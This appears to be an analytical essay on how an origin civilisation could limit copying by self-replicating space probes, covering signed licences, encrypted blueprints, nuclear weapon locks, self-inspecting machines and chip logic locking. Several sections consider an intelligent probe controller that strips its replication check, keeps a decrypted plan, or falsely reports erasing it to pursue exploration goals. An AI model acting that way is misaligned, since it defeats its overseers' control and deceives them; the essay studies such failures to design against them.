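Safety calculations assume that faults are accidental. Suppose a probe has three gates in series, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing in the on state. The chance that all three fail together is 10^-18. But somebody who edits the blueprint can replace all three with cable in a single session, and the one-in-a-million figures don't measure the chance of that.

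A random error has one chance in 2^64 of matching the stored checksum, but somebody who changes the blueprint can also compute and store a new checksum. A signed fingerprint is better because an editor without the origin key cannot sign a new one, but the editor can still leave out the verifier.

The probe's own controller may be the adversary. Tipler assumed that the probes would have intelligence comparable to a human's, and Wiley expects them to be much more intelligent. A controller that intelligent could write *D′* itself and build from it with an ungated constructor.

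A controller with no hostile motive could build unchecked copies because they help it do its job. Suppose the origin told its probes to explore as many stars as possible and added the check as a restriction. A probe 1,000 light-years from home that asks for a licence waits 2,000 years for the answer. If the controller ranks its plans by the number of stars explored, it will rank a plan with unchecked copies above one that waits for licences. Steve Omohundro described this kind of problem in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), arguing that even a robot built only to play chess would, without special precautions, try to acquire resources and copy itself, because both would help it win.

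An outsider who captures a probe can switch off its controller, so the controller's motives don't matter. The outsider can then read the blueprint, edit out the check in a laboratory and use the probe's own constructor to build the copy. Alternatively, the outsider could keep the check but replace the origin's public key in the blueprint with their own. The descendants' verifiers and gates would still work perfectly, but they would reject every licence from the origin and accept the outsider's.

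Capture is most useful to a civilization that could not design a self-replicating probe but can alter one. Wiley sets aside malevolent civilizations that deliberately release cancerous probes, because neither Tipler nor Sagan had them in mind in their debate. That is fair for a debate about mutation, but an origin that wants to control copying has to consider them, and every additional probe is another one they could capture.

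### Loyal probes and disloyal ones

The check seems to achieve nothing if a probe can deliberately redesign its copies. A probe loyal to the origin won't copy itself without permission, so it doesn't need the check, while one that is disloyal and capable can build copies without it.

The verifier is useful to a loyal probe, which tries to follow the origin's orders and so needs to know which orders are real. Without signatures, anyone with a transmitter could send it a convincing instruction to build a thousand copies. Only the gate seems unnecessary to a loyal probe.

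The gate is useful against faults that don't bypass it. For example, a damaged probe's controller might get stuck and repeat its last order to build. The verifier finds that the licence has already been used and keeps the gate shut, so the fault does no harm. Over thousands of years, such faults may be far more common than deliberate attempts to get round the check.

A probe might also want to copy itself without permission but lack the skill to remove the check. Its controller may be able to run a blueprint but not write one. The gate stops such a probe for as long as it lacks that skill. In the plain design, removing the check takes little skill, and the probe has centuries to learn it or to build itself a better computer.

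Uncertainty is harder to deal with, because a loyal probe that has heard nothing for 10,000 years can't tell whether the origin is withholding permission or no longer exists. The check requires it to wait, but the probe might conclude that the origin would have wanted the exploration to continue, and remove the check out of loyalty. Wiley suggests that if we can't imagine a group of brilliant and wise humans becoming a cancer on the galaxy, we should dismiss the idea for probes too. But the comparison with humans isn't reassuring, because distant settlers have often stopped taking orders from home, including many who were neither stupid nor wicked.

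The origin is uncertain too, because it can't be sure before launch that its probes are loyal. That is a reason to include a check, which takes few resources and stops damaged and less capable probes. But disloyalty is more dangerous than random error, because random errors strike one probe at a time, whereas a flaw in the controller's goals is in the blueprint and therefore in every probe. If the design has a one in a hundred chance of being disloyal, that is also the chance that the whole fleet is disloyal.

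One reply to the dilemma is that a probe that values the licence will also preserve the check in its copies. Omohundro argues that a system that judges its plans by its present goals will usually try to keep those goals, because a successor with different goals would probably do less to achieve the present ones. A probe that wants no unlicensed copies to exist therefore has a strong reason to give each child a working check and to inspect the child before releasing it. Wiley similarly says that an intelligent probe should easily recognise a severely abnormal offspring.

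The reply depends on what the probe values. If it values exploration, and the licence is a restriction the designers imposed from outside, Omohundro's argument implies that it will preserve its interest in exploration and treat the check as an obstacle. If it cares only about its own obedience to the rule, it has no particular reason to care whether the copies its copies build obey it too. The reply works only if the probe's goal covers all later generations and stays unchanged through thousands of years and billions of copies.

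If the goal does cover them, safety depends mostly on the probe's loyalty, as the dilemma says. But a loyal probe still has a reason to keep the gate in its copies. It can inspect a child before launch, but it can't inspect the child's controller after 5,000 years of radiation. A gate that shuts when that controller fails protects what the parent values.

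## Encrypting the blueprint so that building needs the key

The best reply that cryptography offers is to encrypt the blueprint, so that the probe has nothing to build from until the key arrives.

Designers of much smaller machines had a similar idea. In 1999 and 2000 the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, drew up safety guidelines for machines that build with individual molecules. Freitas and Merkle, who helped to draft them, list two design rules that involve encryption. One is that a self-replicating device carrying a full description of its own manufacture should encrypt it so that any copying error randomizes the blueprint. The other is that designers should use encrypted instructions to discourage "irresponsible proliferation and piracy". Encryption can achieve the first rule's purpose, but it may fail to prevent proliferation after a machine has decrypted its instructions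 even once.

### A test and a necessary input

With a gate, the probe's program amounts to

if Verify(*pk*, *L*, *σ*) = accept, then build(*D*),

where *L* is the text of the licence. Anyone who deletes the condition still has build(*D*), which works. With encryption, the probe carries *C* = Enc(*K*, *D*) instead of *D*, where *K* is a secret key, and the program becomes

build(Dec(*K*, *C*)).

Deleting the decryption step leaves build(*C*). Without the key, *C* looks like random noise, and the constructor can't make anything from it. Guessing a 256-bit key would take more than 10^45 years, even for a computer that tried a trillion trillion keys a second.

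The signature test only decides whether construction starts, so a machine that skips the test can still build. If the blueprint is encrypted, construction can't succeed without the key, even in a machine that skips every check.

Encryption also fits von Neumann's scheme well, since the copier can duplicate *C* as easily as *D*. Only the constructor needs the blueprint decrypted.

### Copying errors and pirates

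The effect of a copying error on an encrypted blueprint depends on the cipher. Many ciphers combine the file with a stream of key bits, one bit at a time. Flipping one bit of *C* then flips only the same bit of the decrypted plan, so a harmful one-bit mutation would survive decryption. The Foresight rule therefore needs a cipher that mixes the whole file, so that one wrong bit in *C* changes about half the bits of the plan. Even if the constructor needed only 1,000 of those bits to be right, the chance that all of them were right would be about 2^-1000.

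A probe can't skip decryption the way it can skip a checksum comparison, because the constructor can't use *C* while it is encrypted. But a single uncorrected error in *C* leaves a probe unable to reproduce, so designers would still want several copies of *C* and a way to correct errors in them. Errors can also occur in the decrypted plan while the constructor is working from it. These may ruin the child, but its descendants don't inherit them, because the child's tape is a copy of *C*.

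Piracy is different because a pirate wants the plan itself, and can wait for the machine to decrypt it or take the key from wherever the machine stores it. Film studios have the same problem with encrypted discs, since every player must be able to decrypt the film.

Freitas and Merkle report that the physicist Freeman Dyson found the use of encryption against hijacking the most interesting idea in the guidelines. He wondered whether cells had evolved encrypted genes to keep viruses from taking over their machinery. But a virus doesn't need to read a cell's genes, because it brings its own and the cell's machinery builds from them. Similarly, somebody with an unencrypted blueprint from elsewhere could feed it to a probe's constructor without decrypting *C*. Encryption protects the origin's blueprint, but only a restriction on the constructor could keep other blueprints out.

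### A licence that is also the key

The origin could send the key in a signed message, but it is neater to make the signature itself the key. This arrangement uses identity-based encryption, in which any string of text can serve as a public key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir asked for such a system in 1984, with email in mind. Alice would encrypt a message to the string "bob@company.com", and Bob would get the matching private key from an authority that holds a master key. *Identity-Based Encryption from the Weil Pairing* (Boneh and Franklin, 2003) gave a practical construction. For probes, the origin is the authority, and the string is the text of a licence, such as "Probe 17 may build one probe, to be numbered 18, at Tau Ceti".

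The construction uses a group of points on an elliptic curve. Let *g* be a fixed element of the group. Raising *g* to a power is easy, but nobody knows a feasible way for an ordinary computer to recover the power from the result if the group is well chosen. Some curves also have a pairing, a function *e* that takes two elements of the group and gives an element of another group, with the property that

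*e*(*g*^*a*, *g*^*b*) = *e*(*g*, *g*)^(*ab*).

The origin's secret key *sk* is a number, and its public key is *pk* = *g*^*sk*. A hash function *H* turns any text into an element of the first group. In *Short Signatures from the Weil Pairing*, Boneh, Lynn and Shacham define the signature on a text *L* as

*σ* = *H*(*L*)^*sk*.

Cryptographers call this a BLS signature, after the three inventors. Anyone can verify it by testing whether *e*(*σ*, *g*) equals *e*(*H*(*L*), *pk*).

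In the Boneh–Franklin scheme, the private key for the identity *L* is also *H*(*L*)^*sk*. To encrypt the blueprint key *K* to the licence text, the origin picks a random number *r* and computes two values:

*U* = *g*^*r* and *W* = *K* · *e*(*H*(*L*), *pk*)^*r*.

*K* is here coded as an element of the second group, as in the tutorial *Boneh-Franklin IBE*. When the licence *σ* arrives, the probe recovers the key by computing

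*K* = *W* / *e*(*U*, *σ*).

This works because *e*(*U*, *σ*) = *e*(*g*^*r*, *H*(*L*)^*sk*), and powers can change places in the pairing, so this equals *e*(*H*(*L*), *pk*)^*r*. For example, suppose *H*(*L*) is *g*^5, *sk* is 7 and *r* is 3. The origin multiplies *K* by *e*(*g*^5, *g*^7)^3, which is *e*(*g*, *g*)^105. The licence is *g*^35 and *U* is *g*^3, so the probe divides by *e*(*g*^3, *g*^35), which is also *e*(*g*, *g*)^105. If the licence were for another text with the hash *g*^11, its signature would be *g*^77, and the probe would divide by *e*(*g*, *g*)^231 and get the wrong key.

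Boneh and Franklin credit the cryptographer Moni Naor with observing that any identity-based encryption scheme yields a signature scheme. The signature on a message is the decryption key for that message treated as an identity. To verify the signature, anyone can encrypt a random value to that identity and check whether the signature decrypts it. A false licence therefore fails to decrypt the blueprint for the same reason that it fails verification.

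An outsider with every earlier licence also could not open a blueprint key encrypted to a text that the origin never signed. Boneh and Franklin call a scheme secure if an attacker who collects the private keys for any other identities it chooses still learns nothing about a message encrypted to a new one. They prove that their scheme meets this definition if a certain problem about pairings is hard and the hash functions behave like random ones.

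With this scheme, replication goes as follows:

1. Before launch, the origin encrypts the blueprint *D* under a random key *K*, encrypts *K* to the licence text, and loads only the encrypted versions into probe 17.
2. When the origin wants a copy, it signs the licence text and sends *σ*.
3. Probe 17 uses *σ* to recover *K*, and *K* to recover *D*.
4. The constructor builds a new machine from *D*.
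5. The copier duplicates the encrypted blueprint *C* and puts it in the new machine.
6. Probe 17 encrypts *K* to the text of the licence that probe 18 will need, which takes only the public key, and stores the result in probe 18.
7. Probe 17 erases *K* and *D*.

Up to the second step, this is a real improvement on the gate. An outsider who captures probe 17 before any licence arrives cannot edit the blueprint to remove anything, because the outsider cannot read it. (The outsider could still take the probe apart and study the hardware.)

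An ordinary signature can be public, since a licence for probe 17 does nothing for probe 30. But when the signature is also a key, anyone who overhears it and has the matching ciphertext can decrypt the blueprint. The licence becomes a kind of password again, so the origin would have to encrypt each one to its intended probe.

With encryption, naming a star in the licence also no longer restricts its use to that star. In the original design, the probe rebuilt the licence text from its own navigation records, so a licence for Tau Ceti failed elsewhere. But a decryption key for "Tau Ceti" opens its ciphertext at any star. In Boneh and Franklin's example, Alice encrypts a message to Bob's address, the current year and the words "clearance=secret". This restricts the message to people with clearance only because the authority refuses to issue the key to anyone else. The origin can likewise check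 the facts before it issues a licence, but decryption doesn't involve checking them again.

### Keys that survive quantum computers

A large quantum computer could recover *sk* from *pk* on any elliptic curve. Its owner could then sign every licence and open every blueprint. Encryption is more vulnerable to this than signing is, because an attacker can record a ciphertext now and decrypt it centuries later. If a signature scheme is about to fail, the origin can tell loyal probes to adopt a new one, but it can't recall encrypted blueprints that others have already copied.

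Gentry, Peikert and Vaikuntanathan (2008), in *How to Use a Short Basis*, built an identity-based scheme on lattices, which no quantum algorithm had broken at the time. Its public key is a table *A* of random numbers modulo *q*, with more columns than rows. Hashing the licence text gives a list of numbers *u*, and a licence is a list *σ* of small whole numbers for which

*Aσ* = *u* (mod *q*).

Ordinary algebra quickly finds solutions with large entries, but finding one with small entries is hard for anyone except the origin. The origin's secret key is a "short basis", a set of short vectors that generate the lattice belonging to *A*.

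To encrypt one bit *k* of the blueprint key, the sender picks a random list *t* and small random errors *x* and *x′*, and computes

*w* = *A*ᵀ*t* + *x* and *c* = *u*·*t* + *x′* + *k*·⌊*q*/2⌋.

The holder of the licence calculates *c* − *σ*·*w*. Since *σ*·(*A*ᵀ*t*) equals (*Aσ*)·*t*, which is *u*·*t*, those terms cancel and leave

*x′* − *σ*·*x* + *k*·⌊*q*/2⌋.

The errors and the entries of *σ* are small, so the result is close to 0 if *k* is 0 and close to *q*/2 if *k* is 1. If the solution had large entries, the term *σ*·*x* would be too large for the bit to be recovered. Gentry and colleagues remark that extracting the key for an identity is "entirely equivalent to signing that identity" in their signature scheme, so the licence is also the key in the lattice version. The licences are much longer than BLS signatures because their size grows roughly with the square of the security parameter.

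Anthropic's quantum attack of November 2026 applies to lattices with extra algebraic structure, which designers add to make schemes efficient. According to KIberblick's *KI und Kryptografie* (2026), the attack exploits that structure. The random tables in the 2008 scheme lack it, so an origin that used them could avoid this line of attack, though its keys would be larger.

The most cautious choice would be to give up the combination and use a scheme that needs neither curves nor lattices. Before launch, the origin could encrypt *K* under a separate random key for each numbered licence and keep the list of those keys at home. To permit a copy, it would send one key from the list in a message with a hash-based signature. However, a parent could no longer prepare the encrypted key for a licence that the origin hadn't planned, because only the origin would have the list. With either scheme, the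 origin can be confident that nobody opens the blueprint before it sends a key.

### Where the key is when the probe copies itself

The origin has to decide whether to put the key on board, send it once, or send it afresh for every copy.

If every probe carries the key, it can decrypt its blueprint at any time. The encryption still randomizes copying errors, but it doesn't limit copying unless something else keeps the probe from using the key. If that safeguard is a signature test, the design again depends on a check that a probe could leave out of its copies.

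Boneh and Franklin describe a way to limit the damage when a device that carries keys is lost. Suppose people encrypt Bob's mail to the date on which they send it, and he goes away for a week. He can leave his master key at home and put only seven daily keys on his laptop, so that a thief who takes the laptop can read only that week's mail. If an origin similarly gave a probe the keys for its next seven licences, a thief would need only one of them, because they would all open the same blueprint rather than different messages.

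The origin can control whether copying starts by sending the key once, after the probe has arrived and reported that all is well. If the origin decides against copying during the flight of several thousand years, it sends nothing, and the probe explores one star and stops. Once the origin sends the key, the probe and its descendants can keep copying without further permission.

If the origin sends a new licence for each copy, a probe that follows all seven steps can build exactly one copy per licence. The origin's control over copying depends on the erasure in step 7, because a probe that skips it is no longer limited to one copy per licence.

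| Where the key is | Copies possible before any message | Copies possible after one message, if the probe erases the plan | Copies possible after one message, if it keeps the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| On board | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Sent once for the whole line | None | No limit | No limit |
| Sent afresh for every copy | None | One | No limit |

### The probe can keep the plan

The constructor needs the decrypted plan, and a machine that has kept that plan no longer needs the key. Suppose probe 17 receives a genuine licence for one copy, decrypts the plan *D*, and keeps it. It can build probe 18 as permitted and then build others from the same plan. It can also write *D* on each child's tape in place of the encrypted version *C*, so those children will never need a key. Their line grows in the same way as the line that had lost the check.

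Encryption therefore moves the weak point from the check before construction to the erasure of the plan afterwards, which somebody can also leave out. The origin cannot confirm the erasure from light-years away, because a machine can report that it erased the file without having done so.

The plan also stays decrypted for a long time, since a probe in Kowald's example takes about 500 years to build its first copies. The probe could decrypt one page at a time and erase each before opening the next, which would protect most of the plan if an outsider seized the probe partway through. This would not protect the plan from the probe's own controller, which could save each page as it was decrypted.

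Accidents are much less of a problem than someone keeping the decrypted plan on purpose. To start an unlicensed line by accident, a probe would have to fail to erase the plan, start building again without an order, and put the decrypted plan on the child's tape. If each fault had an independent one-in-a-million chance per copy, all three would happen together about once in 10^18 copies. Among Wiley's 100 billion copies, the expected number of accidental cases would be 0.0000001.

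Boneh and Franklin's email system shows why revoking a key can work for email but not for a probe. If people encrypt Bob's mail to his address and the current year, he needs a new key every January. A company that dismisses him can stop issuing him keys, so he can't read mail encrypted for later years. He can still read old mail that he decrypted and saved, which the company presumably accepts. But every new copy of a probe is built from the same blueprint, so once a probe has decrypted and saved it, the origin can't prevent more copies by withholding keys.

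The need for repairs further limits what the origin can encrypt, because a probe that maintains itself for thousands of years needs plans for its pumps, computers and engines long before any licence arrives. Those plans make up much of the blueprint, and the origin can encrypt only the rest.

A probe may also be able to build copies without the key. Encryption makes it infeasible to recover the origin's design for an engine, but a probe with a capable controller needs only a design that works, and it already has a working engine on board. The length of a 256-bit key determines how hard the key is to guess, and inventing whatever the encrypted page describes may be far easier.

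### Different keys, stages and different plans

Giving each copy its own key would not let the origin limit the number of machines. If the origin encrypts the blueprint separately for copies 18, 19 and 20, a probe with the licence for 18 cannot open the file for 19. But the two files contain the same plan apart from the serial number, so the probe can keep building from the file it has already opened.

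Releasing the key in stages is more useful. The origin could divide the blueprint into five parts, for example mines, refineries, computers, engines and final assembly. It would send the first key unprompted and each later key only after a report on the previous stage. If the reports looked wrong, it could stop, and the probe would have only part of the plan. For an origin on Earth and a probe at Tau Ceti, about 12 light-years away, the four exchanges would add at most 96 years. At 1,000 light-years they could add 8,000. The origin would still depend on reports that the probe itself writes, and once the first copy was complete, the probe would have all five parts, so the origin could not prevent a second copy by withholding keys.

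The origin could also make each copy's plan different. If the plans differed only in part numbers or the arrangement of cables, though, the plan for copy 18 would still produce a working probe, and the probe would build copy 18 over and over. A new key is necessary each time only if the old plan stops working after one use, and it's hard to see why it would if the constructor, the kind of rock and the sunlight are the same.

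Plans could reasonably differ between stars, because a probe near a dim red star needs larger solar collectors than one near a star like the Sun. A plan made for one might fail at the other. That could slow an unlicensed line at each new kind of star if its controllers couldn't adapt the collectors, but it wouldn't prevent repeated copying at the same star.

Differences that don't affect how the probe works can also help identify the source of a copy. If every licensed plan has its own pattern of cables or screws, someone who later finds an unlicensed machine can tell which probe's plan somebody kept. According to Freitas and Merkle, the Foresight guidelines also recommend designs that make replicators traceable and leave audit trails. A trace helps someone who can act on it, but the marks would survive only if the builder didn't think to remove them, and comparing the plans from two probes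 would reveal many of them.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

Engineers have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock meant to prevent unauthorised use of a weapon. President Kennedy ordered PALs installed in June 1962, mainly because the United States kept weapons in Europe and didn't fully trust its allies with them. Bellovin (2004) pieced together an account of PALs from public sources in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*.

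The early locks resembled the gate in probe 17. They interrupted part of the weapon's electrical system, and a skilled person could in principle wire around them. Bellovin says this was difficult, and that some locks had false markings to mislead people who didn't have the manual. Designers later buried the locks deep inside the weapons and surrounded them with a tamper-resistant skin. A modern weapon also disables itself permanently after too many wrong codes. As far as Bellovin could tell, the newest type of lock can't be bypassed.

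Many people suppose that modern locks go further and make the code a necessary input. A weapon works properly only if certain events happen at exactly the right times, so its designers could encrypt the timing data and have the arming code decrypt it. Someone who cut out the lock would then lack the timing data. Bellovin lists this among the possible principles but found no published evidence for it, and he considers some versions very hard to build. His other hypothesis is that the lock is a set of switches in the power supply, protected by a skin that defeats attempts to reach them. If that is right, the lock is still a gate, and it works because nobody can reach it.

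Bellovin concludes that such a lock must meet two conditions to be secure. The vital secret must be kept outside the device, so that nobody can learn it by taking the device apart, and the lock must block a path that every use of the weapon has to take. An encrypted blueprint meets the first condition before a licence arrives, because the key is still at home. It meets the second for the first copy, because the constructor needs the decrypted plan. It meets neither for later copies, because the probe then contains the plan and can bypass the decryption.

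Bellovin also suggests that the President's authorisation messages could carry a digital signature and the key that decrypts the arming codes. Such a message would be close to a licence that is also a decryption key, an arrangement that suits a weapon better than a probe. Using a weapon destroys it, so its code has nothing left to unlock. An officer who learns the code for one weapon may be able to open others in the same group, but he can't learn from it how to make more.

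The people in charge of a lock can also undo it. The American military resisted the locks at first, partly because it feared they would make the weapons less reliable. According to Bellovin, the launch code on missiles based in the United States was 00000000 for a time. An origin would be similarly tempted to put the key on board the probe, since a single lost transmission could otherwise end the probe's line after a flight of thousands of years. But an onboard key would defeat the encryption, much as the all-zero code defeated the lock on the missiles.

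Weapons and self-replicating probes differ most in what happens after a lock disables them. A modern weapon that disables itself when someone tampers with it has to go back to the plant for reassembly, and the thief doesn't own a plant. A probe that detected tampering could likewise erase its encrypted blueprint and burn out its own circuits. That would be effective against an outsider who had no other factory and had captured the probe before it received its first licence. But a replicator can do its own manufacturing, so a probe that had already kept the decrypted plan and a working constructor elsewhere could make new circuits and write a new tape.

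## Reading the design from the finished machine

Even if the origin never sends the key and the blueprint on board stays encrypted, the probe itself is a complete example of what the blueprint describes. Anyone who wants a copy could measure the machine instead of reading the file.

Von Neumann rejected the idea of copying a machine by examining it directly. In his grid, a machine can find out the state of a square only by stimulating it and watching the reaction. This works for a tape because its squares are inactive. But stimulating one square of a working machine might change other parts of it, so the copier could alter the original by examining it. He also thought that copying a machine without a description of it would very likely lead to a contradiction like Richard's paradox, in which a definition refers to a list that includes the definition itself.

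### Laing's self-inspecting machines

In the 1970s the computer scientist Richard Laing showed that self-inspection can work in an idealised world. According to Freitas and Merkle, his machines are chains of simple units, like large molecules, which compute and build by sliding past each other and detecting and changing each other's states.

The original chain has four parts and no blueprint. A special-purpose constructor can make only a fixed set of tools, while a general-purpose constructor follows any description. There is also a destroyer, and an optional section that can be anything. Freitas and Merkle give the process in seven steps:

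1. The special-purpose constructor builds an analyser, an inferrer, a second general-purpose constructor and a second destroyer.
2. The analyser identifies every unit of the original chain. The inferrer turns the findings into orders for the new constructor, which builds an emitter, a device that can put out a description of the original.
3. The emitter produces the description.
4. The new destroyer removes the emitter.
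5. The original destroyer removes the four tools.
6. The original general-purpose constructor follows the description and builds a second chain with all four parts.
7. The original destroyer removes the description.

This avoids the regress because the description covers only the original chain, and the machine makes that description when needed and then discards it. The analyser works along the chain unit by unit, so it never has to handle the whole machine at once.

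If the optional section is the check, the seven steps copy it along with everything else, and the new machine waits for a licence like its parent. But from step 3 onwards an unencrypted description exists, which is equivalent to *D*. A controller that wants unlicensed copies can delete the check from it to get *D′*, skip step 7, and write *D′* on the child's tape. After that, the line can use von Neumann's ordinary scheme and never inspect anything again. So the inspection has to succeed only once, and it can take centuries. (The parent's gate still controls its own constructor, so the first build needs a bypass, as before.)

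A machine can also read its design from a switched-off twin instead of from itself, as in a variant by Laing described in *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), the report of a NASA study. Hiding a part from the machine doesn't always hide the part's design. The same report describes a machine by the computer scientist James Thatcher that cannot look at one of its own circuits. The circuit outputs a description of everything except itself, and it is simple enough that the machine can work out from this output how the circuit must be built.

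### A circuit that oversaw its own copying

*Toward Self-Replication of Robot Control Circuitry by Self-Inspection* (Suthakorn and Chirikjian, 2006) describes physical versions that students built in a 2003 course at Johns Hopkins University. Each electronic component of a control circuit carried a black-and-white code. A reading head moved along the circuit and sent the codes to that same circuit, which opened the feeder holding the matching part. The part slid down a ramp into place in the replica. A second version used a moving table made from modified LEGO pieces, with a light sensor to read the codes. Neither version stored any instructions for building the circuit.

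The machines copied only the control circuit. People had built the table, the sensors and the feeders, filled the feeders with finished components, and labelled every component so that the sensor could recognise it. Suthakorn and Chirikjian compare the circuit to deer, which reproduce without reproducing the forest they live in. A probe would also have to copy the equipment and make the components. It would have to recognise an unlabelled transistor, find out what it is made of, and make another from rock.

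Self-inspection was, in their experience of watching students try both methods, sturdier and less complicated than a universal constructor. The NASA group instead recommended a stored program for a whole lunar factory because the alternatives were more complex. Both judgements are plausible. Reading the circuit is easier than writing code for it when there are a few kinds of labelled parts, but this advantage disappears when the machine has to make the parts.

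The NASA report illustrates the difference with a row of robots, each complete except for one fuse. A working robot can "reproduce" by plugging a fuse into its neighbour, though nearly all the work was done before it started. Building a copy from raw lunar soil is many orders of magnitude harder. The student machines are much closer to the robots with missing fuses.

### Getting at the inside

Freitas and Merkle report that the engineer George Friedman doubted self-inspection could work in a machine built at molecular scale. He accepted that it might work in a cellular automaton, or with parts that carry serial numbers. But in a machine with "moles of parts", he could not see how sensors would reach the interior, which is most of the machine. A mole is about 6 × 10^23, the number of atoms in 12 grams of carbon. Even with access to every atom, an instrument that identified a billion atoms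 per second would need 19 million years to read a mole of them.

This objection is strong for a machine that has to examine its own interior while it keeps working, but weaker if there is a spare to take apart. An inspector can grind a spare pump away layer by layer and photograph each layer, which ruins that pump but leaves the others running.

The inspector also doesn't need to record every atom. A steel beam is much the same all the way through, and measuring one bolt is enough to describe ten thousand identical ones. The NASA group estimated that the program for replicating its lunar factory would need at most about 10^12 bits. An instrument collecting a million useful bits per second could gather that much in about 12 days, although finding out which measurements are useful would take far longer. Friedman's objection is therefore less convincing for a factory of furnaces and pumps, like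 the one Freitas proposed, than for a molecular machine whose interior hardly repeats.

Inspection is also harder when the machine can't be stopped, for the reason von Neumann gave. Reading a switched-off twin solves this for many parts, but it has a cost. A chip that holds its program only while it has power is blank by the time anyone opens it. A probe with a single reactor may not be able to shut it down for a look inside. (Designers can also make hardware that destroys itself when someone opens it.)

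### Structure and process

Even a perfect scan may not be enough to build from. Thatcher showed that a machine can reproduce from a description of itself instead of building instructions, but only if it can turn the description into the right actions. This is easy in Laing's world because a unit's type and position are all the information a constructor needs to place another one, which is not true of real materials.

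The best turbine blades in jet engines are single crystals of a nickel alloy, with narrow cooling channels inside. The manufacturer forms the channels around a ceramic core, which it later dissolves, and grows the crystal by drawing the mould out of the furnace at a slow, carefully chosen speed. An inspector can measure the finished blade's alloy, channels and crystal direction, but not the core or the speed. Similarly, a microscope can reveal the layers of a finished chip, but not the light-sensitive coatings that the factory washed off after making each layer, or the order and temperature of hundreds of steps.

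Some parts need only the right shape and metal. Chirikjian proposed a lunar factory that would launch its offspring across the Moon with an electromagnetic railgun. The components for one railgun would weigh hundreds of thousands of tons, so the factory would bring only a few samples from Earth. It would make moulds from the samples and cast thousands of copies in lunar metal, without needing any description of the components. Much of a probe's heavy structure might be just as easy to copy.

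The manufacturing process is usually hidden from the buyer, who never sees the factory. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech Part 3* mentions the common instinct that a factory must be much bigger and more complex than whatever it makes. A self-replicating probe is an exception because the factory is part of the product. An inspector who takes apart the furnace and coating tank, as well as the blade and chip, will learn a good deal about how to use that equipment. The inspector may still lack the recipes, meaning the temperatures, times, sequences and consumed materials, if they exist only in encrypted files.

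Tolerances can also stay hidden from an inspector. If a shaft measures 5.02 millimetres, the inspector can't tell whether the designers wanted 5.02, wanted 5.00 and allowed some error, or wanted 5.05 and the shaft has worn down. Measuring a hundred such shafts averages out random errors but not wear that they all share. The origin key also stays secret, since the machine never contained it, but a builder who leaves out the check doesn't need the key.

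A capable probe could probably rediscover many recipes by experiment. Suppose a recipe has six settings with ten possible values each. Trying all million combinations at one a day would take about 2,700 years. But a nearly right recipe usually makes a nearly good part, so the probe can improve one setting at a time. If the settings didn't affect each other at all, 60 trials would be enough. Real settings do affect each other and real recipes are longer, so the actual number would be somewhere between 60 and a million, or even higher. The search is still much easier than guessing an encryption key, because a key with one wrong bit produces output that looks just as random as a key with a hundred wrong bits.

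The probe can also compare its attempts with the finished part, which shows that the part can be made and lets the probe check whether it has succeeded. Because the probe needs repairs, here too the origin could keep secret only the recipes for parts that never wear out or that the probe carries enough spares of.

If a recipe was too hard to find, the probe could change the design to avoid needing it. It could run its engine cooler and use ordinary cast blades, or build larger, slower chips. The copy would be worse than the original, but it would only have to be good enough to build another. Process secrets would stop a probe with little skill and delay a more capable one. But nobody can calculate a minimum delay the way cryptographers can estimate the work of guessing a key.

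### Chips that need a key

Chip designers have a smaller version of the same problem, and researchers have measured how well one solution works. A designer usually sends the plans for a chip to another company's factory, which could secretly make extra chips and sell them. In *EPIC* (2008), short for "ending piracy of integrated circuits", Roy, Koushanfar and Markov proposed that the designer add extra gates to the circuit, each controlled by one bit of a secret key. If a bit is wrong, its gate inverts a signal it should pass unchanged, or passes unchanged a signal it should invert, and the chip miscalculates. The designer supplies the key only after the chip is made.

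The technique is now usually called logic locking. Older papers called it logic encryption, but *A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (2026) uses "locking" instead because nothing in the circuit is encrypted. The factory can see every gate and wire and lacks only the key. Someone who has taken a probe apart but can't decrypt its files is in much the same position.

Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, tested that protection against an attacker who also has a working, unlocked chip and can observe its outputs. They unlocked 418 of 441 circuits (95%) locked with six published schemes, and found all six schemes vulnerable. Their method needed only a small number of carefully chosen inputs.

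Researchers responded with schemes such as SARLock and Anti-SAT, in which each wrong key spoils the output for only one input pattern. This makes the exact key hard to find, but it also lets the chip work almost perfectly with a wrong one. In a circuit with 64 inputs, a wrong key would cause an error on one pattern in 1.8 × 10^19. Somebody building unlicensed probes would accept that error rate. *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust* (2026) criticises some schemes on these grounds. It adds that a lock isn't robust if an attacker can recognise the protective circuitry and neutralise it without finding the key, which is also the weakness of the check in *D′*.

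*Revisiting Logic Encryption* (Karn, Mankali and colleagues, 2025) reports that by the end of 2025 researchers had challenged most locking schemes, and that recent attacks mostly didn't need a working chip. One attack was up to 100% accurate against a leading scheme. Another program learned to recognise what parts of a circuit do, such as adding numbers, and could still recognise them when they were locked, without looking for the key. That is enough for a redesign, since anyone who knows that a block is an adder can build their own.

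Karn and colleagues propose scrambling the circuit with a standard cipher and adding a second circuit that corrects its outputs. Their scheme did better than earlier ones, but they tested it only against attackers without a working chip. A probe trying to copy its own chips has working ones in its computer.

Ciphers seem to help. *Hardware-Efficient Compound IC Protection with Lightweight Cryptography* (2026) reports that existing attacks broke several current locking techniques with little computing effort, but the same kinds of attack failed to find the key of SOHNI, a scheme based on a lightweight cipher, within three days on a server with 32 processors. Three days is a short test for a lock that has to last thousands of years, though a good cipher could well keep its key secret for thousands of years.

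A probe can also succeed without finding the key. The parent's chips already work, so the parent holds whatever unlocks them, and an identical chip would accept the same key. A builder who understands what a chip does can instead replace it with an unlocked one.

The 95% figure doesn't transfer directly to probes either. Most of this research uses small standard circuits without memory. An attacker can also try millions of inputs per second on a chip, whereas testing an engine takes much longer. But the research does show that withholding a key from someone who has the full structure and a working example protects much less than the key's length suggests.

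### Inherited faults and scattered controls

Copying by inspection also lets accidental damage to the check pass from parent to child. Children built from a blueprint don't inherit a jammed gate, but a self-inspecting probe copies the gate as it finds it. If the contacts have welded together, every child gets welded contacts, and the line multiplies as freely as one built from *D′*.

Freitas and Merkle report that Peter Silcox warned of this danger. Self-inspection makes evolution possible because it lets changes in the machine itself pass to later generations. If a random change disabled the part meant to prevent evolution, nothing would restrain that machine's descendants.

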